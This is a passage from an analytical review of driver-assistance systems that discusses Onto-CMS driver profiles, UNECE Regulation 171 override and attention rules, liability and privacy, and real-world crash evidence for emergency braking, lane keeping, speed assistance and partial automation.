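*Ontology-Based Customisation Management System for Driver-Vehicle Interfaces* (Cappelli and Di Marzo Serugendo, 2025) describes Onto-CMS, a University of Geneva prototype for Level 3 and 4 cars that makes part of this decision. It deals with displays, alerts, comfort settings and similar preferences, but not with shared steering.

An ontology of driver profiles contains the rules for changing settings. Drivers can change some settings freely, such as the music, others only under certain conditions, and the rest never. The researchers sorted the settings by working through standards on usability, security and data protection. They drafted the ontology with ChatGPT's help, then checked it by hand against the standards and published research.

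A linked database, called a knowledge graph, holds current facts about each driver. For example, the ontology might limit how far novices can change the driver-assistance settings, while the database records that Luc is a novice. A request goes through six steps:

1. The driver asks for a change on the car's screen.
2. The system looks up in the ontology whether the rules allow the change for that kind of driver.
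3. It looks up this driver's experience, saved preferences and restrictions in the database.
4. If both checks succeed, the request goes to the computer that controls the function. Otherwise the driver gets a refusal and nothing changes.
5. That computer makes the change and reports success or an error.
6. The system updates the profile and tells the driver.

The main example is Anne, a fictional 60-year-old with forty years of driving experience, hearing loss and poor peripheral vision. She asks for a different driving mode, new comfort settings and jazz, and wants to remove the "emergency pedal icon" from the display. The system keeps the icon but grants her other requests.

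Anne may still enlarge the icon or increase its contrast because of her impairments, but she may not hide it, shrink it below a minimum size, make it fainter or change its basic shape. Letting preferences make a warning easier to notice but never harder is a sensible principle for other safety settings too, although a bigger icon could still cover something else on the screen.

### Two scripts about Anne

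Cappelli and Di Marzo Serugendo describe their main contribution as making accidents less likely and addressing liability. Their evidence about accidents is two short scripts in which a cyclist approaches Anne's car from a side street. In one, Anne brakes in time if the icon is on the display and has a collision if she has hidden it. In the other, a large, high-contrast icon leads to prompt braking, while the standard icon leads to a delay and a possible accident.

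The researchers wrote these outcomes into the scripts as if-then instructions. Nobody drove a car or a simulator, and the researchers didn't measure reaction times or count crashes. The scripts' assumption is also doubtful, because a driver with forty years of experience doesn't need to look for a picture of a pedal before braking.

The researchers also compared Onto-CMS with ordinary program code, which blocked the removal of the icon just as well. Unlike Onto-CMS, the ordinary code prevented Anne from enlarging the icon, but only because the researchers had written it to lock the icon for anyone with an impairment. Reversing that rule would have removed the difference.

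They argue that an ontology is easier to maintain because a change in Anne's profile automatically changes what she may do. That may be true of a large system with many rules. But ordinary code can also read a stored profile, and with either design somebody has to record that Anne's eyesight has got worse.

Rules in an ontology can also contain mistakes. The published query that gives Anne permission to enlarge the icon treats her impairments as optional, so it would return the same permission for a driver with perfect sight and hearing. This does little harm when the change can only make the icon clearer, but a similar mistake in a rule about novices could let them change settings that the designers meant to lock.

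Cappelli and Di Marzo Serugendo also suggest that customisation contributed to the death of Walter Huang, whose Tesla hit a concrete barrier in 2018 with Autopilot on. But by their own account, the car misread the lane markings, failed to detect the barrier and did not warn him effectively. None of these failures involved a setting he had customised. Onto-CMS is a clear example of how to protect a setting, but it provides no evidence that doing so prevents accidents.

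### Profiles that loosen and profiles that tighten

A driver profile can make a car drive more aggressively or more cautiously. It might store a preference for high speeds and short following distances, or it might cap a new driver's speed. Profiles that make driving more aggressive need stricter limits because they put other people at risk without their consent.

Under the original text of UNECE Regulation 171, a driver using a Level 2 system may set a maximum speed above the limit for a particular stretch of road, but can't have the car remember that choice. The car must not offer a default setting such as "always 10 km/h over", and the system must be off at the start of every trip, whatever the driver chose last time. The car must also show a visual signal when it exceeds the local limit.

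When the tired driver entered the 80 km/h zone, the system would have had to lower its maximum speed to 80. The manufacturer may let the driver reject such a change, and the driver can always press the accelerator. A recorded habit of driving at 90 cannot substitute for either action.

The rule for following distance is looser. A car may save a gap setting of less than two seconds if it permanently displays the setting or notifies the driver of it when the system first comes on during a trip. At 90 km/h, a one-second gap is 25 metres, less than half the 58 metres that the RSS formula required even for a quick response in the earlier example. It is odd that a car may store a preference for following closely but not one for driving slightly too fast.

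When a profile tightens the limits, the driver may want to remove them. A parent might cap the speed of a teenager's car, or a court might order a limiter for somebody who keeps speeding. Either limit works only if the driver can't cancel it, so someone else has to control that part of the profile.

It matters who imposes the limit. A court hears the driver's side and allows an appeal, and a parent who owns the car could refuse to lend it at all. A manufacturer that imposed a limit because its software had classified a customer as reckless would have neither justification. The limit also has to apply to the right person. A limit set on the car restricts everyone who borrows it, while a driver can escape a limit set in their profile by borrowing another car.

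### Three kinds of speed assistance

Speed assistance works very differently depending on whether the driver, the profile or the law has the final say. The table compares three versions for the tired driver, who is doing 90 km/h in an 80 km/h zone.

| Kind | What the car does | Who decides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory | Shows the limit or sounds a warning | The driver | Easy to ignore |
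| Overridable | Slows to 80 unless the driver presses harder or rejects the change | The driver, by a deliberate act | Overriding can become a habit |
| Non-overridable | Will not exceed 80 | The car, as it understands the law | A wrong limit traps the driver |

De Winter's proposal to make speeding impossible belongs in the last row. The usual objection is that drivers sometimes need extra speed to get out of danger. Suppose a car has to gain 50 metres to overtake a lorry doing 70 km/h. At the 80 km/h limit, this takes 18 seconds and 400 metres of road. At 90 km/h it takes 9 seconds and 225 metres, so breaking the limit halves the time spent in the oncoming lane. A limiter would make some overtaking unsafe, but a driver who knew about it beforehand could stay behind the lorry.

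Mistakes about the limit are a better reason to allow overrides. If a car identified the limit correctly 98% of the time, a driver who passed 50 speed signs a day would get about one wrong limit a day. A car that read a 50 km/h sign on a slip road and applied it to the motorway could cause a crash behind it. With an advisory system, the same mistake would only annoy the driver, and with an overridable one, the driver could correct it by pressing the accelerator.

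Overridable assistance seems the best default for most drivers because it makes speeding a deliberate act and still lets the driver correct the car's mistakes. A non-overridable limit is easier to justify for someone a court has found dangerous. Even then, the designer could enforce the limit only where the map and the camera agree on it, and use a higher cap elsewhere.

### What the driver can overrule under Regulation 171

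Drivers must be able to override or switch off a Level 2 system safely at any time. The effect of an override depends on which control the driver uses.

| What the driver does | What the system must do |
|---|---|
| Brakes harder than the system | Stop controlling the speed until the driver separately reactivates it |
| Accelerates harder than the system | Give way, then return to its current maximum speed |
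| Steers | Give way, without requiring a force above 50 newtons |

Fifty newtons is roughly the weight of a 5 kg bag. On a steering wheel with a radius of 19 centimetres, it produces a torque of 9.5 Nm. Tecnalia's experimental wheel could pull with up to 15 Nm, which a driver would need about 79 newtons to resist. Its strongest setting would probably not be allowed in a Level 2 car on sale under these rules.

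The braking rule is also awkward for cooperative systems. BMW's iX3 speeds up again by itself after the driver brakes gently, and it isn't clear that this fits the wording of the original regulation, which UNECE has since amended.

The driver's priority applies to the continuous assistance. Emergency braking is a separate function. Every car with a Level 2 system must have it, and the Level 2 system must not switch it off or suppress it.

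The traffic rules mainly restrict what the system itself proposes or does. It must not suggest a manoeuvre that would cross a line illegally, and it must not change into a lane meant for oncoming traffic. The car won't offer to cross the solid line to pass the cyclist, but if the tired driver steers across it, the car must let them, even though this breaks the law.

UNECE accepts that systems may not be able to follow every traffic rule in every country, and relies on the driver's involvement to make up for this. That is reasonable if the driver knows the local rules and is watching, but it offers little protection when the car misreads a sign in a country the driver has never visited.

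### When the driver stops responding

The driver has priority only while available to exercise it. The regulation sets a sequence of warnings for a driver who looks away from the road while travelling faster than 10 km/h. The table shows the latest permitted time for each warning and the distance a car covers in that time at 90 km/h.

| Time since looking away | What the car does | Distance covered |
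|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | Asks the driver to look at the road | 125 m |
| 8 seconds | Repeats the request more insistently | 200 m |
| 13 seconds | Tells the driver to take control immediately | 325 m |
| 18 seconds | Starts to bring the car to a safe stop | 450 m |

A manufacturer can make the car act sooner or skip a stage. If the driver takes both hands off the wheel, the car must prompt the driver to put them back within 5 seconds, or within 10 if it can confirm that the driver is watching the road. A driver who repeatedly fails to respond should lose access to the system for the rest of the trip, at the latest the second time the car begins one of these stops.

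The sequence would be too slow to protect the cyclist. From 100 metres behind, the tired driver's car would reach the bicycle in about five seconds, just as the first request became compulsory, so emergency braking would have to prevent the collision. The sequence is better suited to a driver who has fallen ill or asleep on a clear road.

Ford's American system restarted its count after a glance at the road of 0.2 seconds. Under Regulation 171, a glance that short can also count as renewed attention, but the manufacturer must have a way to deal with drivers who keep looking away briefly, for example by requiring a longer look or issuing a request immediately.

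UNECE has loosened some of these rules since 2024. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024), it has adopted amendments that let the system start manoeuvres and skip hands-on requests. GlobalAutoRegs also describes a later proposal on when a car may withhold those requests on "highway-like" roads.

### Advisor, Co-Pilot and Guardian

Huang and colleagues propose giving the AI three roles with different powers. The Advisor only provides information and warnings, so the driver makes every decision. The Co-Pilot adjusts the steering, brakes or speed when the driver does too little, for example by slowing the car if the driver misses a stop sign. The driver can override the Co-Pilot at any time. The Guardian takes full control in an emergency and can override the driver.

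For the tired driver, the Advisor might suggest a break, the Co-Pilot might steer gently back into the lane, and the Guardian would brake if a collision with the cyclist were close. Authority then depends on the degree of danger, which drivers could learn easily. But this scheme doesn't address manoeuvres that are illegal but safe. If the driver deliberately crossed the solid line on an empty road, the Co-Pilot might resist, the driver could override it, and the Guardian would have no reason to act.

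The boundary between the roles depends on the predicted risk of a collision. Huang and colleagues give a risk above 95% as an example of when the Guardian might step in. Even if the car estimated risk perfectly, up to one in twenty of those interventions would be unnecessary. A lower threshold would prevent more crashes but also override more drivers who had the situation under control.

Some of the lines proposed for the Co-Pilot could also confuse drivers about their role. One is "I'll handle the lane-keeping while you rest your hands." In a car approved under the original Regulation 171, the system would have to ask within ten seconds for the driver to put their hands back on the wheel.

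The researchers tested the roles in an online survey of 519 people, who found all three equally useful and satisfying, so the results give no reason to prefer one. But the survey was about electric scooters, with warnings through smart glasses, a voice assistant and vibrating handlebars. The researchers chose scooters because they are simple and less risky for early work, and say driving studies are under way. People who like the idea of a Guardian on a scooter might feel differently about a car that takes over the steering at 90 km/h.

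### The claims of driver, profile, law and car

Drivers have the best claim to the final say in ordinary driving. The law holds them responsible, and it is unfair to blame people for a car they can't control. They may also have information the car lacks, such as that a police officer has just waved them across the line. But this argument depends on the driver being competent, so it fails for drivers like the man in Katy, who had the final say over his car and pressed the accelerator to the floor.

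A profile can record a lasting need, such as Anne's need for bright warnings, so she doesn't have to explain it on every trip. But a stored preference may be out of date, and the driver's current command should normally override it. The exception is a choice about drowsiness that the driver made in advance, while rested.

Giving the law the final say protects people outside the car and treats all drivers alike, since nobody can buy or configure an exemption. But the car enforces the law as its software interprets it, and that interpretation may rely on a worn road marking or leave out an exception. The driver can't explain the circumstances to a speed limiter, as they could to a police officer.

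There is a strong case for giving the car's emergency functions the final say in the last second or two before a collision, when no driver could react in time. The case is weaker earlier, when the driver has more time to act.

It therefore makes sense for the final say to depend on the decision. The profile can determine the music and the size of the warnings. The car can keep to the speed limit unless the driver deliberately overrides it, and it can be designed not to start an illegal manoeuvre. When a collision is imminent, the car can brake without the driver's approval.

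A drowsy driver who insists on steering across the line is harder to fit into this scheme. The car may not be able to detect whether the movement is deliberate, and resisting it could push the car towards the cyclist. Slowing down gently is safer than resisting the steering, since it gives everyone more time and does little harm if the driver is alert. The driver would then keep the final say over direction, and the car would have more control over speed.

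### Who is liable after an intervention

Regulation 171 makes the driver responsible for controlling the car, but that does not settle who should pay if the car helped cause a crash. The driver may have had no realistic chance to prevent what the car did.

American regulators are examining this problem in Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a Level 2 system despite its name. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) opened an investigation covering about 2.9 million cars. It lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes, with 23 people injured and none killed. The most common complaints were that cars drove through red lights or into lanes for oncoming traffic. Some cars reportedly stopped at a red light and then drove through it, which would surprise a driver who had just seen the car stop correctly.

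NHTSA still describes the driver as fully responsible, including for obeying traffic laws, but it is also asking whether the car's unexpected moves left the driver enough time to supervise it. In *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), NHTSA told Tesla to assess, for each crash, whether an attentive driver could have intervened, and to list the warnings drivers get when the system does something that may be illegal.

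The 58 incidents don't show whether the system breaks the law more often than people do. That comparison would require the distance driven with the system on, which NHTSA has also requested, and a similar count for ordinary drivers. Passengers in a driverless taxi can't supervise its driving. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*, reports that the agency is reviewing a petition about Tesla's taxis.

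In Europe, manufacturers may be liable for a confusing interface. Cappelli and Di Marzo Serugendo cite the legal scholar Botero Arcila, who argues that EU law on product liability and AI requires a design that lets people supervise the system effectively. If a driver misses a warning because the display is poor, the manufacturer may have failed to meet that requirement. If the design complied with European standards, the injured person would first have to show that it was not transparent enough or that nobody could properly audit it.

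Customisation makes such cases harder because there are no agreed tests for a customised interface. A court would have no objective way to decide whether the manufacturer should have let Anne shrink a warning. Her consent might not protect the manufacturer either. Pattinson and others argue that a driver's consent may be invalid if the interface explains the risks badly, so a long agreement on a touchscreen may give the manufacturer little protection.

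Both sides will often be partly at fault. Widen and Koopman propose separate rules for cars being tested, cars driving themselves and cars driving under supervision, with criteria for when a person's own negligence counts. The table shows possible arguments in the case of the tired driver.

| What happened | Case against the driver | Case against the manufacturer |
|---|---|---|
| The car steered back into the lane and hit the cyclist | Was drowsy and speeding | The car's steering caused the collision |
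| The driver overrode the steering and hit the cyclist | Rejected a correction | The car did not explain the danger |
| A stored preference had silenced the warning | Chose the setting | Should have locked the setting |

To settle any of these cases, a court would need to know what the driver did, what the car did and which settings were active, so cars need to keep records. In Katy, investigators used such evidence to check the driver's account. The records could also reveal a lot about people who have done nothing wrong.

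### The costs of keeping a profile

Anne's profile contains her age, hearing loss and poor peripheral vision. Other profiles in the Geneva prototype label drivers as "anxious" or "aggressive". The car needs some of this information to help them, but an insurer could use it to raise their premiums, or an employer to refuse them a driving job. A driver who feared this might hide an impairment and so lose the brighter warnings.

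Cappelli and Di Marzo Serugendo plan to remove or generalise details that could identify a driver and to let people correct or delete their data, but they have not yet built these protections. Anonymising data can protect copies that leave the car, but it can't fully protect the profile inside, because the car has to recognise the driver to apply the right settings. Keeping the profile in the car and storing only what each function needs would reduce the privacy risk. For example, the car can display larger text by storing the driver's preferred text size without the diagnosis behind it.

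Drivers also have to trust that manufacturers follow the rules. The EU's distraction-warning systems are meant to be "closed-loop", so that the driver's data stay within the system. According to Carscoops' *Every New Car In Europe Now Spies On Your Face*, privacy advocates complain that no independent audit confirms this. The article also relays a report, originally from the Belgian broadcaster VRT, that Volvo processes driver-monitoring data on outside servers. The claim about Volvo is third-hand, but an audit could settle whether it is true.

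Driver profiles can be unfair even if nobody leaks them. A rule for all novices, for example, restricts careful beginners along with reckless ones. Judging each driver individually would be fairer but more intrusive, because the car would have to watch everyone more closely.

Mistakes in a profile also last longer than mistakes about a driver's state. A false drowsiness alarm may be over in a minute, but a driver whom the software wrongly labels "aggressive" could face restrictions for years without knowing why. The label might be wrong because a relative borrowed the car, or because the driver braked hard several times to avoid other people's mistakes. Drivers should be able to see and challenge such a label, and it should expire. If it limits what they can do, a person outside the manufacturer should hear the challenge.

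## What road trials and crash records show

Who has the final say is a separate question from whether sharing the driving makes anyone safer. Nearly all the experiments so far took place in simulators or on test tracks, where hardly anyone can get hurt, so researchers measure steering errors and near misses instead of injuries. A few simpler systems, such as emergency braking, have been on sale long enough for researchers to look for their effects in police and insurance records.

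### Four kinds of evidence

The table ranks the evidence by how directly it measures harm, with the weakest kind first.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it usually leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator or test track | Whether a design changes how people drive in a situation that researchers can repeat | Whether the change lasts, or prevents crashes |
| Road trial | Whether drivers use the system, and how it affects their speed or braking on real trips | Whether it prevents crashes, because few trials are big enough |
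| Insurance claims | Whether cars with the system cause less damage, including in bumps that police never see | What kind of crash it was, and on what road |
| Police records matched to each car's equipment | Whether cars with the system have fewer of the crashes it is meant to prevent | Whether the system was on |

Ranking the evidence by how well it shows cause and effect would give a different order. In a simulator, researchers can randomly assign drivers to get help. In crash studies, drivers have chosen their own cars, and those who pay extra for safety equipment may already be more careful. These studies can correct for age, sex and other recorded factors, but not for caution.

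### Emergency braking

The broadest estimates come from PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025). PARTS is a partnership between NHTSA and the car industry. Nine manufacturers listed the equipment they had fitted to 98 million cars from model years 2015 to 2023. MITRE, which runs the partnership as an independent third party, matched those cars to police reports from 16 states and found that 7.7 million had been in crashes. The manufacturers helped direct the work, so the study isn't fully independent of them.

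PARTS had no data on how far each car had been driven, so it used crashes in which another vehicle hit the car from behind as a measure of how much time the car spent in traffic. The car's own emergency braking should have little effect on those crashes. The following numbers are invented.

| | Hit the vehicle in front | Another vehicle hit it from behind |
|---|---|---|
| Cars without emergency braking | 1,000 | 1,000 |
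| Cars with emergency braking | 300 | 600 |

The right-hand column suggests that the equipped cars did 60% as much driving as the others. If the system had no effect, the equipped cars would have hit about 600 vehicles. They hit 300, so the estimated reduction is 50%.

This method, called quasi-induced exposure, overstates the benefit if emergency braking makes a car more likely to be hit from behind, for example because it stops the car for no reason. The error would probably be small. If equipped cars were 5% more likely to be hit, an estimated reduction of 49% would be about 47% after correction.

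The table gives the estimates, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. Each estimate is the reduction in one type of crash compared with cars that lack the system.

| System | Type of crash | All crashes | Moderate injury or worse | Serious or fatal injury |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking | Hitting the vehicle in front | 49.1% (48.5 to 49.7) | 55.3% (53.8 to 56.8) | 41.8% (36.2 to 46.9) |
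| Pedestrian emergency braking | Hitting a pedestrian or cyclist | 8.5% (3.6 to 13.2), injury crashes only | 7.9% (2.1 to 13.3) | 10.0% (1.5 to 17.8) |
| Lane departure warning only | Leaving the road | 2% (−0.5 to 4.7) | 5% (−0.7 to 9.4) | Not significant |
| Warning and lane keeping | Leaving the road | 5% (3.1 to 7.4) | 9% (5.1 to 13.2) | Not significant |
| Warning, lane keeping and lane centring | Leaving the road | 4% (1.3 to 7.4) | 11% (4.9 to 15.9) | 12% (0.9 to 21.2) |

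The evidence that emergency braking prevents rear-end crashes is very strong, partly because a different method produced the same result. Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system?*, estimated mileage from odometer readings and found that on motorways and similar roads, Nissan Rogues with emergency braking had 49% fewer rear-end crashes per mile than those without it, though with a much wider interval (29% to 64%). The paper's discussion section gives the reduction as 51%, apparently because the equipped cars' crash rate was 0.51 times that of the others.

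Newer systems also seem to work better. The estimated reduction in crashes rises from 45.5% for model years 2015 to 2017 to 51.6% for 2021 to 2023. Few recent cars lack emergency braking, so there are few to compare against, and newer cars have fewer crashes for other reasons. PARTS therefore subtracted an allowance for those other improvements.

The benefit is smaller in the worst crashes, perhaps because they often involve high speeds or impaired drivers. PARTS had too few fatal crashes to produce a stable estimate for them. It also could not tell whether the brakes prevented a crash or made it less severe.

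For the tired driver approaching a cyclist, the relevant row is the one for pedestrians and cyclists, where the reduction is under a tenth. The 49% covers only crashes between two vehicles. Several designs in earlier sections rely on emergency braking to protect the cyclist if everything else fails, and these results suggest that it would often fail to do so.

Automatic braking may work better in newer cars. The University of Michigan Transportation Research Institute (UMTRI, 2026) matched about 12 million General Motors (GM) vehicles from model years 2020 to 2024 to more than 700,000 crashes in 18 states. It estimates that pedestrian braking reduced injury crashes with pedestrians by 35%, about four times the industry-wide figure. It also found that vehicles with emergency braking had 57% fewer rear-end crashes with at least a minor injury, close to the 55% in the table.

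GM's pedestrian system may be better than average. But GM supplied the equipment lists, and UMTRI's announcement gives no margins of error. PARTS found no statistically significant improvement in pedestrian braking across the industry over time. Until other manufacturers' cars show a result similar to GM's, a reduction of about a tenth is the safer assumption for cars in general.

### Lane keeping

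Lane departure warnings have no clear effect on crashes. Cars that also steer back into the lane leave the road slightly less often, with a larger reduction in injury crashes. UMTRI estimated a roughly similar reduction in injury crashes, 14%, for GM's lane keeping.

Drivers who turn lane keeping off may explain part of the weak result. Cicchino cites a study in which only about half of drivers left it on. If half the cars in the records had it off, and their drivers were otherwise as likely to leave the road as the rest, a 5% reduction across all equipped cars would mean a reduction of about 10% in cars with it on, still far below the figure for emergency braking.

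Lane centring steers continuously, whereas lane keeping acts only near the edge of the lane. The crash records give little reason to think that continuous steering prevents more crashes than occasional steering. PARTS describes the combination that includes centring as having the greatest and most consistent benefit, but its intervals overlap almost entirely with those for lane keeping alone, and its estimated benefit for all crashes is slightly lower.

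The method is also less reliable here. Crashes in which a car leaves the road tend to happen in rural areas, while rear-end collisions are more common in traffic. If people in towns were more likely to buy cars with lane keeping, those cars would leave the road less often even if the system did nothing.

### Insurance claims and driver monitoring

The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), a research body for American insurers, studied claims for Mazda cars from model years 2015 to 2023. According to Mazda's *New Study Shows Strong, Compounding Safety Benefits* (2026), claims for damage to other people's property were 13% lower with basic emergency braking and 39% lower with the fullest package. Injury claims were 9% lower with basic emergency braking and 21% lower with the fullest package, but the 21% figure was not statistically significant.

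The study can't show whether Mazda's Driver Attention Alert prevented any crashes, although Mazda lists driver monitoring among the technologies that are helping to reduce claims. The fullest package included the alert, but it also added pedestrian detection, adaptive cruise control, lane keeping, better headlights and automatic braking in reverse. HLDI linked the most notable extra reductions to the two braking systems, and braking in reverse mainly prevents bumps in car parks.

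Claims data can also mislead because the average claim can rise while roads become safer. Suppose drivers make 80 claims of $2,000 and 20 of $10,000, an average of $3,600. If emergency braking prevents half the small crashes, the average rises to about $4,700, but the total cost falls by 22%. ConsumerAffairs' *Crash-avoidance technology can raise repair bills — and still save drivers money* reports that HLDI found this pattern in a wider group of cars. With a package of crash-avoidance features, the average claim for damage to other people's property was 15% higher, but there were nearly 40% fewer claims and insurers paid out almost 30% less.

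Europe is about to produce better evidence on driver monitoring. *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning Systems Now Mandatory Across All New EU Vehicles* (Larkin, 2026) reports that the EU's distraction-warning rule now covers an estimated 15 million new vehicles a year. On the day the rule took effect, the head of Smart Eye, which sells driver monitoring, predicted in the article that more lives would be saved.

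The European Commission's estimate of the lives its package of safety requirements will save is also a forecast. Analysts make such forecasts by multiplying the number of relevant crashes by each system's assumed effect and by the share of cars that will have it. A forecast like this can help a government decide whether a rule is worth its cost, but it can't confirm the assumed effects. The Commission's estimate also covers many systems together, so even an accurate total would not show that distraction warnings had contributed to it.

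### Speed assistance in New York

New York City began testing speed assistance on its own vehicles in 2022, starting with 50 cars. Drivers sped rarely and braked hard less often, but they disabled the speed cap hundreds of times in the first four months, according to Streetsblog New York City's *City Workers Drove Slower in Speed Governor Pilot* (2023). That is an average of at least four times per car. Some overrides may have been justified, for example where the car had the wrong speed limit.

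A larger trial covered 500 vehicles and 2.9 million miles (4.7 million km). *New York City Intelligent Speed Assistance Pilot Evaluation* (Yahoodik, Epstein and colleagues, 2024) analysed it for the city's fleet department, DCAS. Time spent more than 11 mph over the limit fell by 64%, according to *New York trial confirms ISA effectiveness* (2024) from ETSC, a European road-safety group.

The summaries differ on the baseline for the 64% fall in speeding. ETSC describes a control group, while DCAS (2024) describes the same vehicles before they had the system. A control group would help rule out other explanations, such as new speed cameras or a change in traffic. Either way, a 64% fall is too large to dismiss easily.

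The trial measured only serious speeding, so it would not have counted the tired driver, whose 90 km/h in an 80 km/h zone is about 6 mph over the limit. City employees driving their employer's cars may also accept a limiter more readily than private owners would.

The trial was also too small to show much about crashes. At an invented rate of two crashes per million km, the vehicles would have had about nine crashes without the system. If speed assistance prevented a fifth of them, the difference would be about two crashes, which could easily be due to chance. Slower driving makes crashes less severe, so there is good reason to expect a benefit, but the trial did not measure it. The city has since decided to expand the programme to 2,100 vehicles.

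### Partial automation

Cicchino mainly asked whether partial automation prevents crashes that emergency braking and lane keeping do not. She used police records from 17 states to study Nissan Rogues from 2017 to 2019 and BMWs from 2013 to 2017. All the partial automation systems required hands on the wheel.

For BMW, adding partial automation to lane keeping made no significant difference to lane-departure crashes on motorways (11% fewer, with an interval from 32% fewer to 17% more). For Nissan, the table compares Rogues that had partial automation with Rogues that had only the matching crash-avoidance system. The Nissan results looked much better at first, but they were less convincing after a check of roads with speed limits of 35 mph or less, where drivers seldom use the system.

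| Type of crash | Reduction on motorways | Reduction on roads up to 35 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Hitting the vehicle in front | 26% (0 to 45) | 43% (20 to 59) |
| Leaving the lane | 25% (0 to 44) | 31% (7 to 49) |

The reductions in crashes are larger on slow roads than on motorways, the opposite of what we would expect if the system were preventing these crashes. This suggests that the cars or their owners differed in some other way. Better headlights are one possible explanation, because lane-departure crashes on motorways fell most in the dark. The people who chose the optional system may also have driven more carefully.

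The check is imperfect because the mileage figures were not split by road type. If owners of the equipped Rogues did more of their driving on motorways, they would have more crashes there and fewer on slow roads for the same total mileage. This would hide some of the system's benefit on motorways and create a false benefit on slow roads. Cicchino also had few crashes to work with, and both manufacturers have replaced these early systems.

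Insurance data also leave doubt about whether adaptive cruise control and partial automation reduce crashes. HLDI found that BMWs with emergency braking had 13% fewer claims for damage to other people's property, and those that also had adaptive cruise control had 25% fewer. Cruise control may not explain the larger reduction, because Cicchino found that BMW had paired it with a better emergency braking system, which used a camera as well as radar. Adding partial automation brought no further reduction.

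David Harkey, president of the insurers' safety institute IIHS, compares partial automation to "power windows or heated seats" (IIHS, 2024). The comparison fits the lack of a measured benefit, but partial automation, unlike those features, gives drivers a reason to stop watching the road. Still, the studies did not show that it makes crashes more common.

*Analysis of Field Effects Associated with the GM Super Cruise System* (Leslie, Kiefer and colleagues, 2022) compared cars that had Super Cruise, GM's hands-free system, with similar Cadillacs that had the same crash-avoidance equipment without it. Only 18 of the 276 usable crashes on suitable roads involved cars with Super Cruise, so the data reveal little about the system's effect on crashes. GM paid for the study, and some of its employees co-wrote it.

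In one test, Leslie and colleagues looked at eight relevant crashes of cars equipped with Super Cruise. The system had been in use around the time of one of them, or 12.5%, while drivers used it for about 18% of their driving on such roads. With so few crashes, the difference could easily be due to chance. Even if the system had no effect, there would be a 20% chance that none of the eight crashes happened with it on (0.82⁸ ≈ 0.2), so the test could not have detected a benefit of any size. It could have detected harm only if at least four of the eight had happened with the system on, which would imply a crash rate more than four times as high as with it off. The researchers rightly say that their result is not a definitive conclusion of "no effect".

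Researchers could learn more by recording when drivers use the system. LeBlanc, Leslie and colleagues, in *Results from a Large-Scale Telematic Field Study of a Level 2 System*, collected data from thousands of customers' cars, including 5,829 from the 2021 model year. Cicchino reports that, in this line of research, hard braking was less likely with Super Cruise on than in manual driving under similar conditions. That is a good sign, but it doesn't show whether there were fewer crashes. Cicchino also reports that drivers never used Super Cruise in 28% of the cars that had it.

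Even very good partial automation would prevent only a small share of all crashes. In 2021, 6% of police-recorded crashes in the United States were rear-end or unintentional lane-departure crashes on interstate motorways. If drivers used partial automation for half their motorway mileage, and it prevented every such crash while it was on, total crashes would fall by about 3%. Emergency braking and lane keeping already prevent some of these crashes.

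### Manufacturers' mileage figures

Manufacturers often report how far their cars travel between crashes. This figure can make a useless system look very good, because drivers use assistance mostly on motorways, where crashes are rarer anyway.

Suppose cars have 0.5 crashes per million km on motorways and 2.0 on other roads, and the system has no effect on either rate.

| | Ordinary driving | Driving with the system on |
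|---|---|---|
| Share of distance on motorways | 30% | 90% |
| Crashes on motorways | 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 | 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 |
| Crashes on other roads | 0.7 × 2.0 = 1.40 | 0.1 × 2.0 = 0.20 |
| Crashes per million km | 1.55 | 0.65 |

The system looks 58% safer than ordinary driving although it has no effect on crash rates. If it doubled the crash rate on both kinds of road, its overall rate would be 1.30, and it would still look 16% safer.

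Cicchino notes that interstates carried 26% of American mileage in 2021 but had only 10% of crashes. A system that had no effect on safety, but was used on interstates for 90% of its miles, would therefore appear to reduce crashes by 53% compared with all driving.

When the researcher Goodall adjusted Tesla's published Autopilot figures for the amount of motorway driving, the gap between crash rates with and without Autopilot was smaller than Tesla had reported. Tesla now also publishes figures for other roads. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) reports that, in these figures, Tesla's cars travel further between collisions with Full Self-Driving (Supervised) on than when driven manually.

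Leaving out motorways removes the crudest error, but drivers still choose when to use the system. They may take over in heavy rain or at a difficult junction, and those kilometres then count as manual driving. Comparing the system with the average American car adds another problem, because many older cars lack emergency braking. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* describes the figures as useful early signals but calls for fairer comparisons before anyone draws firm conclusions.

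Outsiders can make a fair comparison if they know where the cars drove. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, compared Waymo's driverless taxis with human drivers in the same areas and years. Companies must report even trivial bumps involving driverless cars, so the researchers read the descriptions and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Only 22% definitely or possibly qualified. Counting only those, Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers. They hit the vehicle in front 91% less often, and other vehicles hit them from behind 40% less often.

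That last figure matters for the method PARTS used, which assumes that assistance doesn't change how often other vehicles hit a car from behind. The assumption was wrong for Waymo, but the method would still have come close, estimating an 85% reduction in hitting the vehicle in front instead of 91%.

Waymo's taxis have no human driver, so the company's result is not evidence for shared control. Most operators of driverless cars don't publish the mileage needed to calculate crash rates. Without it, researchers can compare only the mix of crash types, and *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) acknowledges that this cannot show whether automated cars crash more or less often than people do.

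### Designs without crash evidence

Nobody drove in the studies of adaptive delegation, driver-profile ontologies and run-time ethical rules described in earlier sections, so those studies did not measure crashes and fall below even the first row of the ranking.

| Design | Most realistic test in those studies |
|---|---|
| Manager that chooses between driver and automation | Simulated junction with two programmed drivers |
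| Ontology that controls a driver's settings | Scripts with outcomes written in advance |
| Ethical rules enforced while the machine runs | 750 simulated situations for a care robot |

Research on delegation may soon progress to simulator tests. In NCST's *Evaluating User Acceptance and Effectiveness of Cognitive Measurements and Intervention*, a project listed by a transport research centre at the University of California, Davis, researchers plan to interview truck drivers and then run a simulator study. The truck will intervene when it detects that the driver is cognitively impaired, and the researchers will vary what triggers the intervention and how long it lasts. They will measure whether drivers accept, obey or misuse the system.

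The success of emergency braking is a poor guide to how these designs would perform. Even pedestrian braking, the most similar system, uses the same brakes but has a measured benefit about a sixth as large.

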